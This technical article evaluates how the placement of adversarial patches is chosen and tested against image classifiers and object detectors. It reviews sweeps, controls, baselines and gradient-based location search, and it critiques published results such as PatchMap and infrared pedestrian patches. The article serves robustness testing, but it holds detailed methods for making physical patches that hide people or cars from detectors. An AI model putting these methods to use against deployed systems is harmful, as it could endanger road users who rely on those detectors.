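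For a patch that a camera will see from many positions, the tester averages over simulated views t, as in expectation over transformation:

maximise over ℓ in A and p: E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ D(t(x′(ℓ, p))) ]

Here ℓ is a place on the object or in the scene, and its image coordinates change with the view. The simulated views should include realistic errors in placing the patch. In the image files of Du and colleagues, the strips around the car did more damage than the roof patch, but in their video of real cars, the roof patch did more. The average objectness score for a grey car in the sun fell to 25% of normal with the roof patch and 43% with the strips, and for a white car to 29% and 75%. Woo and Lee, who reprint these measurements, suggest that the roof patch stays aligned because it moves with the car, whereas small errors in placement or changes of angle disturb the strips.

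### Controlling for occlusion

A tester can separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the object by putting a plain patch of the same size at the same location. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did this with a white patch. Woo and Lee ran a similar control with random, unoptimised patterns. Without any patch, the mAP was 56.22.

| Location | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised pattern | Further reduction from optimising |
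|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 70% |
| Around the car | 27.28 | 7.46 | 73% |
| Two sides of the car | 39.65 | 10.85 | 73% |

On the roof, the random pattern lowered mAP by 36 points and the optimised patch lowered it by 50. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns. That holds for the objectness scores, which the random roof pattern lowered by only 29%, but not for mAP on the roof. Optimising the pattern had almost the same proportional effect at all three locations (last column), and nearly all the difference in mAP between locations was already there with the random patterns. A tester who saw only the results for optimised patterns could wrongly conclude that the adversarial pattern works best on the roof.

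The control's effect depends on the scene as well as the location. Du and colleagues found that a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness scores by 29% in a side street and 51% in a car park. Occlusion can also have little effect. When Thys and colleagues put random noise on people where the adversarial patch had been, YOLOv2 still detected 87% of them.

Random noise is an imperfect control, because its edges and colours may disturb the detector in ways that a blank sheet would not. A patch in one plain colour is closer to pure occlusion, though a bright colour can also affect the detector, as the red film did. Running both controls takes little effort, since neither needs optimisation.

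Patches that cover no part of an object still need a control. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut ordinary objects out of one image and pasted them into another. The pasted object sometimes changed the detector's labels for other objects in the image, and moving it slightly could change the result. Therefore, if the detector misses an object far from the patch, that is weak evidence that the adversarial pattern caused the miss.

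### Baselines at equal cost

To measure what a location search adds, a tester compares its result with three baselines. A fixed location, such as the centre of the object, shows what a standard test would have found. A random location gives an estimate of the average damage over the allowed set. The best of k random locations shows whether the search does better than random sampling with the same amount of computation.

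In a random baseline, "random" should mean that every location in the allowed set is equally likely. *PBCAT* (2025), a method for training detectors to resist patches, instead draws locations from a bell curve around the centre of the object's box, so central positions come up more often.

As in the DPatch tests, an average over random locations also hides how much the damage varies from one location to another. Reporting a standard deviation does not always show this variation. To test *Segment and Complete*, Liu and colleagues gave each of 1,000 images a random patch location, repeated this three times, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the three mAP scores. That standard deviation shows only how much the average varies between runs.

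Picking the best of k random locations is a strong baseline. With 59 independent draws, the chance that at least one falls among the most damaging 5% of locations is 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 95%. A more elaborate search is worth its complexity mainly when the most damaging region is very small, or when the tester can run only a few trials.

A fair comparison gives the search and each baseline the same total computation, including any used to optimise the pattern. If a search visits five locations and optimises the pattern for 200 steps at each, one fair baseline does the same at five random locations. Another runs all 1,000 steps at one fixed location, which shows whether optimising the pattern for longer would have worked better than searching over locations.

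### Why the worst location looks worse than it is

The more locations a tester tries, the more likely the detector is to fail at one of them by accident. For example, an object whose score is just above the threshold may drop below it after almost any change to the image. Suppose a harmless patch has a 1% chance of causing such a failure at each of 100 locations, and the failures are independent. The chance that the detector fails at none of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, so it fails at one or more locations in 63% of images. A tester who kept only the worst location in each image would therefore report an attack success rate of 63% for this patch, compared with 1% at a random location.

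In practice, failures at different locations are not independent. If a patch 40 pixels wide moves 4 pixels to the right, it still covers 90% of the same pixels, so an accidental failure at one position often recurs at the next. If the 100 locations formed 20 groups of five that always failed together, the chance of at least one failure would fall to 18%. The true figure depends on the image, the detector and the grid spacing, so a tester cannot work it out from the number of locations alone.

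A tester can measure the effect directly by repeating the whole search with a plain patch and using that patch's own most damaging location in each image. If the adversarial patch succeeds somewhere in 80% of images and the plain patch in 30%, then 30% is the fair baseline. Testing the plain patch only where the adversarial patch did best would favour the adversarial patch, because the tester chose those locations to maximise its effect.

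A claim that a detector fails on one particular image needs no further images to confirm it. A location meant for reuse has to work on other images, and choosing the best of many locations using only a few images can exaggerate its success rate. Suppose a patch hides the object in 10% of images at every location, and a tester tries 100 independent locations on 10 images. There is a 72% chance that at least one location will succeed on four or more of the ten. That location would appear to have a success rate of at least 40%, but it would succeed on only 10% of new images. With 1,000 images instead of 10, the best location would typically appear to succeed about 12% of the time.

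The remedy is to choose the location using one set of images and test it on another. How different the second set should be depends on the claim. Du and colleagues optimised their side-street pattern on 780 images and tested it on 63 others from the same street, which supports a claim about that street. Zolfi and colleagues optimised their lens patch on images from two driving datasets and tested it on a third, which is better evidence that the positions of the ovals would work on other roads. Their control patch, whose ovals had random positions, shapes and colours, made YOLOv5 miss 21% of the stop signs, about half as many as the optimised patch. Because all three changed together, the result does not show how much of the difference between the two patches came from location. A patch with the optimised shapes and colours at random positions would have isolated the effect of location.

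## Testing every location and predicting the best one

The most direct way to find the worst-case location is to paste the patch at every allowed location and run the detector each time. This full sweep needs no gradients and cannot miss any location on its grid, but it can take thousands of runs per image. Testers can avoid most of these runs by sweeping a coarse grid first, or by predicting the most damaging location from the content of the image. Both shortcuts can miss the worst location, and measuring how often they do requires a full sweep.

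### The cost of a full sweep

The cost depends mainly on the stride of the sweep, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring patch locations. For a square image W pixels wide, a patch w pixels wide and a stride of s pixels, the number of locations is:

n = (⌊(W − w) / s⌋ + 1)²

The brackets mean rounding down. An 80-pixel patch on a 640 by 640 image at stride 16 has 36 positions across and 36 down, or 1,296 locations. The times below assume a detector that processes 100 images per second.

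| Stride | Locations | Time for one image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,296 | 13 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| 8 | 5,041 | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| 1 | 314,721 | 52 minutes | 36 days |

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of locations to test. The tester should also sweep a plain patch over the same locations, because some look damaging by chance, and this second sweep doubles the number of tests.

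These times apply to a finished pattern. Optimising a new pattern for 200 steps at each of the 1,296 locations would take 259,200 steps per image, or 2.4 hours at 30 steps per second. Large sweeps therefore use a finished pattern. They find the best location for that pattern, but a pattern optimised for a different location might do more damage there.

Small patches need a finer stride. When an 80-pixel patch moves 16 pixels sideways, it still covers 80% of the same pixels, so the detector's output will usually change little. A 20-pixel patch that moves the same distance covers only 20% of the same pixels. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* supports this in its peer-review record, reporting broad vulnerable regions for large patches and more localised peaks for small ones.

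### Coarse-to-fine sweeps

A coarse-to-fine sweep tests widely spaced locations first, then tests more locations around the most damaging ones. In the 640-pixel example, a stride of 40 gives 15 × 15 = 225 locations. Each represents a block of 5 × 5 locations on the stride-8 grid, so testing the rest of a block takes 24 more runs. Doing this for the ten most damaging coarse locations brings the total to 225 + 240 = 465 runs, less than a tenth of the 5,041 in the full sweep.

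The saving relies on the damage changing gradually with location. Suppose the patch hides the object only when its corner falls inside a certain square 24 pixels wide, and does nothing elsewhere. A grid with 40-pixel spacing has a (24/40)² = 36% chance of placing a location in that square, so the coarse sweep would usually miss it. The stride-8 sweep would test nine locations inside it.

A pattern optimised at a single position can be extremely sensitive to location. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained one in the centre of the image, and it lost most of its effect when shifted by one pixel. Even a stride-8 sweep with a random starting offset would have only a 1 in 64 chance of testing the right pixel.

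The tester can reduce the risk by ranking the coarse locations on a continuous measure, such as the object's remaining confidence, instead of counting only complete failures. A location that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the object detected at a threshold of 0.5, but a much more damaging location may be a few pixels away. Spreading out the fine searches also helps, because in an image with several objects, the ten best coarse locations may all surround the object that is easiest to hide, leaving the others unexplored. The tester can estimate how much damage the coarse-to-fine search misses by running the full sweep on a small sample of images, perhaps 20.

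### A complete map for an image classifier

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* introduced PatchMap, the most thorough published sweep of patch locations. The journal version, from December 2025, covers 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset with 1,000 classes. The researchers pasted two finished patterns into each photograph at three sizes, moved them across the image at stride 2, and recorded ResNet-50's predicted class and confidence at each position. ResNet-50 is a classifier, so the results may not hold for detectors.

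The photographs are 224 pixels wide and tall, which gives a grid of 112 × 112 = 12,544 locations. With 2,000 images, two patterns and three sizes, that makes about 150 million evaluations. The article also gives a figure of 110 million, which excludes locations where the patch would stick out of the image. This roughly matches a calculation from the patch sizes. A 50-pixel patch fits at only 88 × 88 = 7,744 of the locations, and the same correction at all three sizes leaves about 118 million evaluations. The August 2025 preprint instead described a sweep of all 50,000 validation images with ten patterns, which would have needed about 19 billion evaluations, and parts of the journal text still describe that sweep.

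The patterns come from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a public set created so that testers would not have to optimise their own. PatchMap used a pilot on 50 images to choose two of the ten patterns. The share of images that the classifier got wrong with the patch at one or more locations ranged from 0.76 for the weakest patterns to 0.94 for the strongest. PatchMap kept the two strongest, optimised for the classes "plate" and "electric guitar", so its results describe unusually effective patterns.

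The pilot also found that stride 2 was no less accurate than stride 1. The researchers attribute this to ResNet-50's first layer, which moves across the image two pixels at a time. That can't fully explain the result, because the layer processes a patch the same way after a two-pixel shift but not after a one-pixel shift. The patterns probably also don't depend on exact alignment, unlike the centre-trained pattern of Pavlitskaya and colleagues. Anyone testing a different pattern should repeat the comparison before skipping pixels.

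The table shows the share of correctly classified images that failed at at least one location, and the average drop in the true class's confidence at the worst location. Any change of label counted as a failure, even if the new label was not "plate" or "guitar".

| Patch width | Share of image area | Images failing at some location, plate | Images failing at some location, guitar | Confidence drop, plate | Confidence drop, guitar |
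|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Shrinking the patch to a twenty-fifth of its area lowered the plate pattern's worst-case success only from 0.84 to 0.69. Some of the classifier's failures may have little to do with the pattern, because it had thousands of chances to fail on each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports no sweep with a plain patch, which would show how often the classifier fails without the pattern. The top row may also come from the article's 50-image pilot, for which it gives the same two values, 0.84 and 0.94. If so, the 0.84 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

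#### How many locations succeed

An image that fails at one location out of thousands is a different risk from one that fails almost everywhere. To tell them apart, let F be the share of locations at which the classifier gets an image wrong. PatchMap's measure is:

ASR<sub>q</sub> = the share of images for which F is greater than q

For example, an image that fails at 3,000 of the 12,544 locations has an F of 0.24, so it counts at q = 0.2 but not at q = 0.3. At q = 0 the measure equals the share of images that fail at some location, which is the worst case. It falls as q rises, and the area under the curve equals the average of F, which is the success rate of a randomly placed patch. The published formula divides by all 12,544 grid points, including those where a large patch does not fit. This may make large patches look less effective than they are, so it is better to divide by the number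 of allowed locations.

The curves of the two 50-pixel patterns cross at a q of about 0.4. The guitar pattern fools more images below that value, and the plate pattern fools more above it. An attacker would therefore do better with the guitar only if they can choose the location. Separate tests on ResNet-50 gave the same result. At random locations the plate succeeded on 39% of images and the guitar on 32%, but at the best location the guitar succeeded on 94% and the plate on 84%. A tester who compared the patterns only at random locations would have discarded the guitar, even though it does more damage at its best location.

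### Predicting the location by segmentation

A sweep of this size is useful partly because it can test cheaper methods. The PatchMap researchers proposed one that never runs the attacked model. It uses a segmentation network, which estimates for every pixel the probability that it belongs to each of several object classes or to the background. The rule puts the patch where it covers the most object:

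S(u, v) = 1 − P)

predicted location = the ℓ in A that maximises Σ S(u, v) over the pixels the patch covers at ℓ

Here A is the allowed set, as before. The researchers computed S with DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network trained on the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC. They compared the predicted location with a random one and with a "fixed" baseline, the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image. These are the success rates for the 50-pixel plate pattern:

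| Classifier | Random | Fixed | Predicted | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* claims that, across the four classifiers with ordinary ImageNet training, the average gain is 8 percentage points over random placement and 13 over the fixed baseline. Its results support the 13-point gain but not the 8-point one. The average gain over random placement is 6 points for those four classifiers and 5 for all six. The paper also reports results for smaller patches and a third pattern, 31 comparisons in all. The rule beat random placement in every comparison, by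 4 points on average and at most 7.

The patch did less damage at the fixed baseline location than with random placement in 30 of the 31 comparisons. A test at a fixed location can therefore understate even the average damage, and the larger claimed gain is mostly due to the weak baseline.

#### How close the prediction comes

A prediction rule should close the gap in success rate between a random location and the best one. For the 50-pixel plate pattern on ResNet-50, the success rate was 0.39 at a random location, 0.46 at the predicted one and 0.84 at the best one, so the rule closed about a sixth of the gap (0.07 of 0.45). It closed less of the gap in the other cases where PatchMap gives a best-location figure.

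| Pattern and width | Random | Predicted | Best location | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 3% |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5% |

The table also shows that location matters more for small patches. Halving the width of the plate pattern cut its success from 0.39 to 0.19 at random locations, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 at the best location.

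These shares are rough because the random and predicted results come from the ImageNet validation set, while the best-location results come from PatchMap's smaller sample. The two sets of results are not directly comparable. With the 50-pixel plate pattern, the average confidence drop on ResNet-50 was 0.69 at the predicted location but only 0.62 at the best one, which would be impossible if both were measured the same way on the same images.

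The rule recovers so little partly because of the size of the objects. If a dog fills a square 150 pixels wide, a 50-pixel patch fits entirely inside it at 101 × 101 = 10,201 locations. The sum of S is nearly the same at all of them, so the rule picks one almost arbitrarily. But the researchers found that distinctive parts of large objects, such as a dog's head, were more vulnerable than the rest, and that much of the object was not especially vulnerable. They also found that the most damaging locations were usually on the object, so segmentation rules out many poor locations but does not identify the best one.

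The rule may also fail on many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because they have no counterpart among the 20 that the segmentation network learned and the network may treat such objects as background. The researchers acknowledge in the peer-review record that the rule may choose the wrong object in a picture with several, and they suggest restricting it to the main object.

Segmentation confidence correlated strongly with the damage above about 0.2, particularly for small patches, but the correlation weakened below that. The researchers attribute this to a background patch acting as a new object that competes with the real one, which makes its exact position matter less. The same patch may do much less damage to a detector, because a detector can report both objects. Faster R-CNN did this when it recognised everything beside Brown and colleagues' 2017 patch.

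A 10-by-10-pixel patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, not the 2% stated in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. A 2% patch would be about 32 pixels wide. According to the paper, the 10-pixel patch fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of images at predicted locations and 18% at random ones. The source of these figures is unclear, because the widths listed for that experiment are 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels. If the patch really was 10 pixels wide, the results would be strong for its size.

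#### Prediction compared with another attempt

A tester who can run the model can simply try a second random location instead. How much this helps depends on how F varies between images. Suppose a third of images fail at 90% of locations, half fail at 18%, and the rest never fail. This would closely match the plate pattern, with 39% success at random locations and 83% of images failing somewhere. A second random attempt would raise success from 39% to 49%, compared with 46% for the segmentation rule. The real distribution may be less favourable, but PatchMap contains the data needed to calculate it.

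The rule is therefore most useful to an attacker who cannot query the model at all, and for choosing where to start a search. In their replies to reviewers, the researchers estimated that segmentation adds about 40% to the running time, compared with 50–60% for methods that use the model's gradients to find important regions. One reviewer called the random and fixed baselines weak and asked for a comparison with the gradient-based methods. The researchers replied that a rule without optimisation should not be compared with methods that optimise. But gradient-based methods for finding important regions need only access to the model and do not optimise the patch, so the comparison would have been reasonable. It has not been done.

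### Saliency maps

A saliency map estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a model's output. Unlike segmentation, it can distinguish a dog's head from its flank if the model relies on the head. Grad-CAM, the most common kind in patch research, takes the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer and computes how strongly the score of the chosen class responds to each one. It then sums the maps, weighted by those responses, and sets negative values to zero.

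Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse. For ResNet-50 and a 224-pixel image, the last feature maps have only 7 × 7 positions, spaced about 32 pixels apart in the original image. Enlarging the heatmap to full size smooths it but adds no detail, so Grad-CAM can indicate a region but cannot rank locations a few pixels apart.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used Grad-CAM to place patches that people would not notice. They gave each location this score and chose the highest:

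G(ℓ) = Σ J(u, v) / Sens(u, v), over the pixels the patch covers at ℓ

J is the Grad-CAM map for the correct class. Sens estimates how easily a person would notice a change at a pixel. It equals 1 / (σ + λ), where σ is based on how much neighbouring pixels vary and λ is a small constant to prevent division by zero. To compute σ, Dutta and Zhang measure the variation horizontally and vertically and use the smaller value, which keeps patches away from straight edges. Dividing by Sens is the same as multiplying by σ + λ, so the score is high where J is high and the pixels vary a lot in both directions.

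Suppose a smooth area on a dog's face has a J of 0.9 and a σ of 0.1, while its rough coat has a J of 0.5 and a σ of 0.4. Ignoring λ, the scores per pixel are 0.09 and 0.20, so the patch goes on the coat, even though Grad-CAM alone would put it on the face. IAP's location is a compromise between damage and concealment, so it is not a reliable estimate of the worst case.

Dutta and Zhang tested IAP on image classification and face recognition. With a patch of 84 by 84 pixels, 14% of the image, it made four ImageNet classifiers output "toaster" for more than 99% of 1,000 photographs. This is weak evidence for the placement rule, because two older attacks with much more visible patches had success rates of 93.6% to 100% on the same task, so a better location could add little at that size. Location could matter more for smaller patches. On one transformer classifier, IAP's success rate fell to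 72.2% when the patch covered 2% of the image. The ablation experiments they describe varied the patch size, the visibility penalty, the method of updating the pixels and the number of updates. None replaced the chosen location with a random one, which would have shown how much the rule contributes.

IAP took about 19 seconds per image on one of the transformer classifiers. Dutta and Zhang attribute most of the overhead to finding the location and suggest a larger stride. An 84-pixel patch covers 7,056 pixels and has 19,881 possible locations in a 224-pixel image, so adding up every window separately takes about 140 million additions. A tester could also avoid this repeated addition by first storing running totals of the map across rows and columns. The program can then calculate each window's sum from four stored values, which takes about 80,000 lookups in all. The same method works for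 the segmentation rule, and it finds the exact maximum at stride 1.

A saliency map of the clean image shows what the model relies on before the attack, but a patch can change that. Dutta and Zhang recomputed Grad-CAM after IAP's attack and checked whether its highest point lay inside the patch. It lay outside in 54% of attacked images for ResNet-50 and 81% for the larger transformer, even though the models gave the wrong label. A clean-image map therefore cannot show every way a patch might do harm.

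Like IAP, *POSES* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seeks a compromise between damage and concealment. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, it uses explanation tools such as Grad-CAM to choose locations where a patch reduces accuracy and is hard for people to notice.

A detector scores each box separately, and each score has its own important regions in the image, so a single saliency map is not enough. *Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM by computing one map per box and combining the maps. A tester who wants to hide one pedestrian would instead use only the map for that pedestrian's box.

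### Location maps for detectors

PatchMap leaves object detection for later work, noting that an image may contain several objects, that a detector must also place its boxes correctly, and that success is measured differently. Published location maps for detectors are much smaller than PatchMap.

McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020), in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, moved a 100-pixel patch across a single photograph of a person and plotted YOLOv3's confidence in the person at each location. The confidence was zero at most locations where the patch was within 25 pixels of the person. They also report that patches along the edges of images left the confidence 0.801 higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 1, than patches in the interior, a difference large enough to decide whether the detector finds the person.

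Covering part of the scene does not explain the effect. Across the 32 training images, the average confidence was 0.904 without a patch, 0.901 with a patch of random noise and 0.189 with the optimised patch. On three further images, the optimised patch lowered the average from 0.978 to 0.297.

The contrast between edge and interior has several possible causes. In a photograph with a person near the middle, the edges are also farthest from the person, so the map cannot separate the effect of being near the edge from the effect of being far from the person. After noticing the weak effect at the edges, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser also restricted training to locations within 25 pixels of the person. If they made the map with the resulting pattern, part of the contrast comes from training. They suggest that the patch fails when it does not touch the parts of YOLO's grid that contain the person,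 but this cannot be a general rule for YOLOv3, because Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed objects it did not touch.

By contrast, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) tested 33 locations in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* and concluded that location has little influence. They attacked a detector that combines four successive frames from a vehicle's camera, using a universal patch 71 pixels wide and covering about 1% of the image. Average precision varied by only a few percentage points between locations.

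Despite that result, the patch's effect could still vary widely between locations within each image. The sweep averages the effect at each location over a whole test set. If the cars are in different places in different frames, a location close to a car in one frame may be far from it in the next, so the averages for different locations come out nearly equal. The sweep therefore does not show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing a location for each frame.

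The patch was also so effective that little accuracy remained to lose. On one of the two driving datasets, it lowered average precision for cars from 73.20 to 6.20. A further drop of three points would look minor but would remove about half of what was left. Some of the damage came from false detections, since the detector often reported cars in the patch itself. False detections lower average precision wherever they appear, which may be another reason location seemed unimportant.

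MohajerAnsari and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether simple image features predict good patch locations against detectors. Their attack describes each candidate location by its distance from the nearest object's box, its overlap with that box, its local texture variation, and whether it touches the image border. As it runs, the attack learns which of these features go with larger drops in confidence. They then removed the features and ran the attack again.

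| Detector | Success with features | Success without features |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 61.3% |

The success rate on Faster R-CNN was nearly the same with and without the features, and on YOLOv5 and YOLOS it was slightly higher without them. However, the attack enlarges the patch when it stops making progress, so a bigger patch can make up for a poor location. On Faster R-CNN, the median number of calls to the detector was 177 with the features and 353 without them, and the median patch area was 0.92% of the image with them and 1.31% without. The features seem to have reduced both there, but they reduced neither on YOLOv5 or YOLOS.

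Detectors still lack a larger map, although computing one would take only hours. Sweeping 500 street scenes at stride 16, with an 80-pixel adversarial patch and then a plain one, takes 1,296,000 runs, or 3.6 hours at 100 images per second. For each location, the tester would need to store every real object's highest remaining confidence and the scores and positions of any false boxes. Those records would be enough to compare the objectives from the previous section without rerunning the detector. They would also allow a fair test of segmentation and saliency rules, with random, predicted and best locations all measured on the same images. The simplest rule to include is the centre of the object's own box, which the detector already supplies and which would serve as a baseline for more elaborate predictions.

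## Moving the patch by gradient and local search

A sweep finds the best location for a finished pattern, but another pattern might do more damage somewhere else. A tester with white-box access can instead optimize location and pattern together, moving the patch slightly as its pixels change. This usually takes far fewer trial locations than a sweep, but because each move is based on the patch's immediate surroundings, the search can end at a mediocre location. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, face recognition and infrared images.

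### Trying small shifts

Rao and colleagues attack image classifiers by alternating between updating the patch's pattern and its location. They take a gradient step on the pattern, raising or lowering every pixel value by a fixed amount. They then shift the patch by s pixels, run the classifier again, and keep the new location if the loss is higher. The full version tries up, down, left and right and keeps the best, while a faster version tries one random direction.

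Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide, the patch is 8 pixels wide with its upper-left corner at column 2 and row 2, and s is 2. The loss is −ln(probability of the true class). It starts at 1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30. After updating the pattern, the attacker tries the four shifts:

| Shift | New corner (column, row) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up | (2, 0) | 1.05 |
| Down | (2, 4) | 1.31 |
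| Left | (0, 2) | 1.12 |
| Right | (4, 2) | **1.46** |

The patch moves right, and the probability of the true class falls to 0.23. In the version that uses less computation, an attacker who drew "up" would have left the patch in place until the next iteration.

A small flaw in the published algorithm is that it compares the loss after each shift with the loss from before the pattern update, so it counts the improvement from the new pattern as part of the shift's benefit. If the updated pattern would have scored 1.50 without moving, the algorithm would still move it right, because 1.46 is higher than 1.20. One extra run of the classifier per iteration would prevent this. The algorithm also checks whether a move is allowed only after choosing the best direction. If that direction leads into a forbidden area, the patch doesn't move, even if an allowed shift would have raised the loss.

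Trying one direction doubles the number of forward passes (runs of the classifier), and trying four multiplies it by five. The running time grows less, because each iteration also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, and trying more directions doesn't add backward passes. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, an iteration takes 1.5 times as long with one direction and three times as long with four.

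### Restarts compared with search

Rao and colleagues tested an undefended traffic-sign classifier that mislabelled 2.7% of clean images. The patch covered 6.25% of the image and could not overlap the central 10 by 10 pixels. They ran each attack 33 times per image from new starting points, and counted an image as an error if any run succeeded or the classifier had already mislabelled the clean image.

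| Patch location | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed, near the top-left corner | 12.5% |
| Random, new for each run | 95.4% |
| Random start, then shifts in one random direction | 98.3% |
| Random start, then the best of four shifts | 98.8% |

The attack at the fixed location also had 33 runs, each with a new starting pattern, so restarting the pattern achieved little by itself. Trying new random locations raised the error to 95.4%, even though the patch did not move during a run. Those 33 runs optimised a pattern at up to 33 of the 336 allowed locations. The full search reduced the share of images that survived from 4.6% to 1.2%, a drop of about three quarters.

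Even that gain may not require a search, since the full version used five times as many forward passes. Rao and colleagues do not report traffic-sign results for random placement with enough extra restarts to match. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the fixed location already produced an error of 99.9%, so neither restarts nor search could add much.

Search helped more on a traffic-sign classifier whose training images contained patches of random noise. Its error was 69.2% with random placement, 79.6% when the search tried one random direction, and 79.9% when it tried all four. Across these two tests, trying all four directions instead of one added at most half a percentage point. A tester on a limited budget should therefore start with random restarts, then add one-direction shifts if restarts stop finding new failures.

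### Optimising the mask

The attacker can also optimise the mask itself. If its values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss has a gradient with respect to every one of them, and the attacker can adjust the patch's shape and location at once. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, did this for pedestrian detection. An infrared camera records heat, and insulating material appears in its images as a region of nearly uniform grey. The patch therefore has no pattern to optimise, and only the mask matters. They minimise:

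total loss = L<sub>attack</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> L<sub>binary</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> L<sub>agg</sub>

The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> balance the terms. L<sub>attack</sub> is the highest confidence score among the detector's boxes. Minimising it alone produces a mask of scattered specks and greys, which no single patch could reproduce.

L<sub>binary</sub> has two parts. The first adds up all the mask values, which favours a small patch. The second applies only to values above a threshold and penalises their squared distance from 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.04, which pushes it towards 1. A value of 0.3 would incur no penalty from the second part, and the first part would push it towards 0.

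L<sub>agg</sub> makes the covered pixels form a connected shape. For each pixel, the method scores how fully the eight surrounding pixels are covered and how well the covered ones touch each other, then multiplies the score by the pixel's own value. A pixel inside a solid block scores highest, while a covered pixel in a chequerboard scores zero because none of its covered neighbours touch each other. L<sub>agg</sub> is the negative of the average score, so minimising it favours solid blocks.

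Wei, Yu and Huang start with random mask values across the pedestrian. At each step they multiply the gradient by a blurred copy of the current mask, which smooths the outline. This also slows growth where the mask is near zero, so the search probably settles on a location early and mostly refines the shape after that.

They tested the method on thermal images in which YOLOv3 had detected the pedestrian with high confidence. With L<sub>attack</sub> alone, the attack succeeded on 100% of images. Adding L<sub>binary</sub> lowered this to 99.6%. Adding L<sub>agg</sub> to make the patch compact lowered it further to 93.6%, while the average connectedness score rose from 0.006 to 0.465.

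#### What the ablation measures

To separate the effects of shape and location, Wei, Yu and Huang moved each learned shape to five random locations on the pedestrian. They also tried five other shapes, such as squares and triangles, at the learned location.

| Shape | Location | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 93.6% |
| Learned | Random | 59.7% |
| Other shapes | Learned | 54.2% |

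The paper also reports 0% when neither shape nor location is learned. It describes no experiment with other shapes at random locations, so this may be the result without a patch.

Moving the learned shape weakened the attack by 34 points, but this drop probably overstates how much the location matters. The optimiser fitted the outline to one part of the body. If it succeeded, small changes to the mask can only weaken the attack, and moving the shape without re-optimising it is a large change. The damage would usually fall even if a different outline worked equally well at the new location. Wei and colleagues also found, on faces, that a pattern loses much of its effect when moved.

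A fairer test would optimise a new shape at each random location. If those shapes succeeded on 85% of images, the learned location would add about 9 percentage points to the success rate instead of 34.

#### Results by angle and distance

Wei, Yu and Huang also filmed a person with a real patch, recording about 200 frames in each condition. In the standard condition, the person stood indoors, facing the camera from 4 metres away. Each row below differs from this condition in one respect.

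| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% |
| Turned by 10° | 92.0% |
| Turned by 20° | 89.1% |
| Turned by 30° | 83.4% |
| At 6 metres | 77.3% |
| Sitting | 76.7% |
| Outdoors | 87.7% |

The attack succeeded in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%) against a two-stage detector for vehicles in aerial images. Successive frames look very similar, so these counts are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate trials would be. The physical tests also had no control with the patch elsewhere on the object, so they do not show how much the location contributed.

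### Choosing the location before the pattern

Some methods use the mask only to find a location, then make an ordinary patch for it. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors together with a tracker, which links the boxes in successive frames to follow each car. They aimed to shift the detected box so that the tracker lost the car. They optimised a mask over the car's rear for 20 steps, then chose the patch-sized window with the highest average mask value as the location and optimised the pattern there.

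The attack succeeded 90% of the time when the aim was to make a car appear in the vehicle's path, and 80% when it was to make one appear out of the way. At random locations on the rear, it succeeded 20% of the time for either aim. Ma and colleagues optimised a new pattern at each random location and used 1,000 steps per attack whether the location was random or chosen by the attack, so this comparison avoids the flaw in the infrared ablation.

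The sample was probably small, because the percentages are consistent with ten video clips per aim. Location may also matter more for moving the bounding box than for hiding an object. The search tended to put the patch on the side of the car opposite the direction the attackers wanted the box to move.

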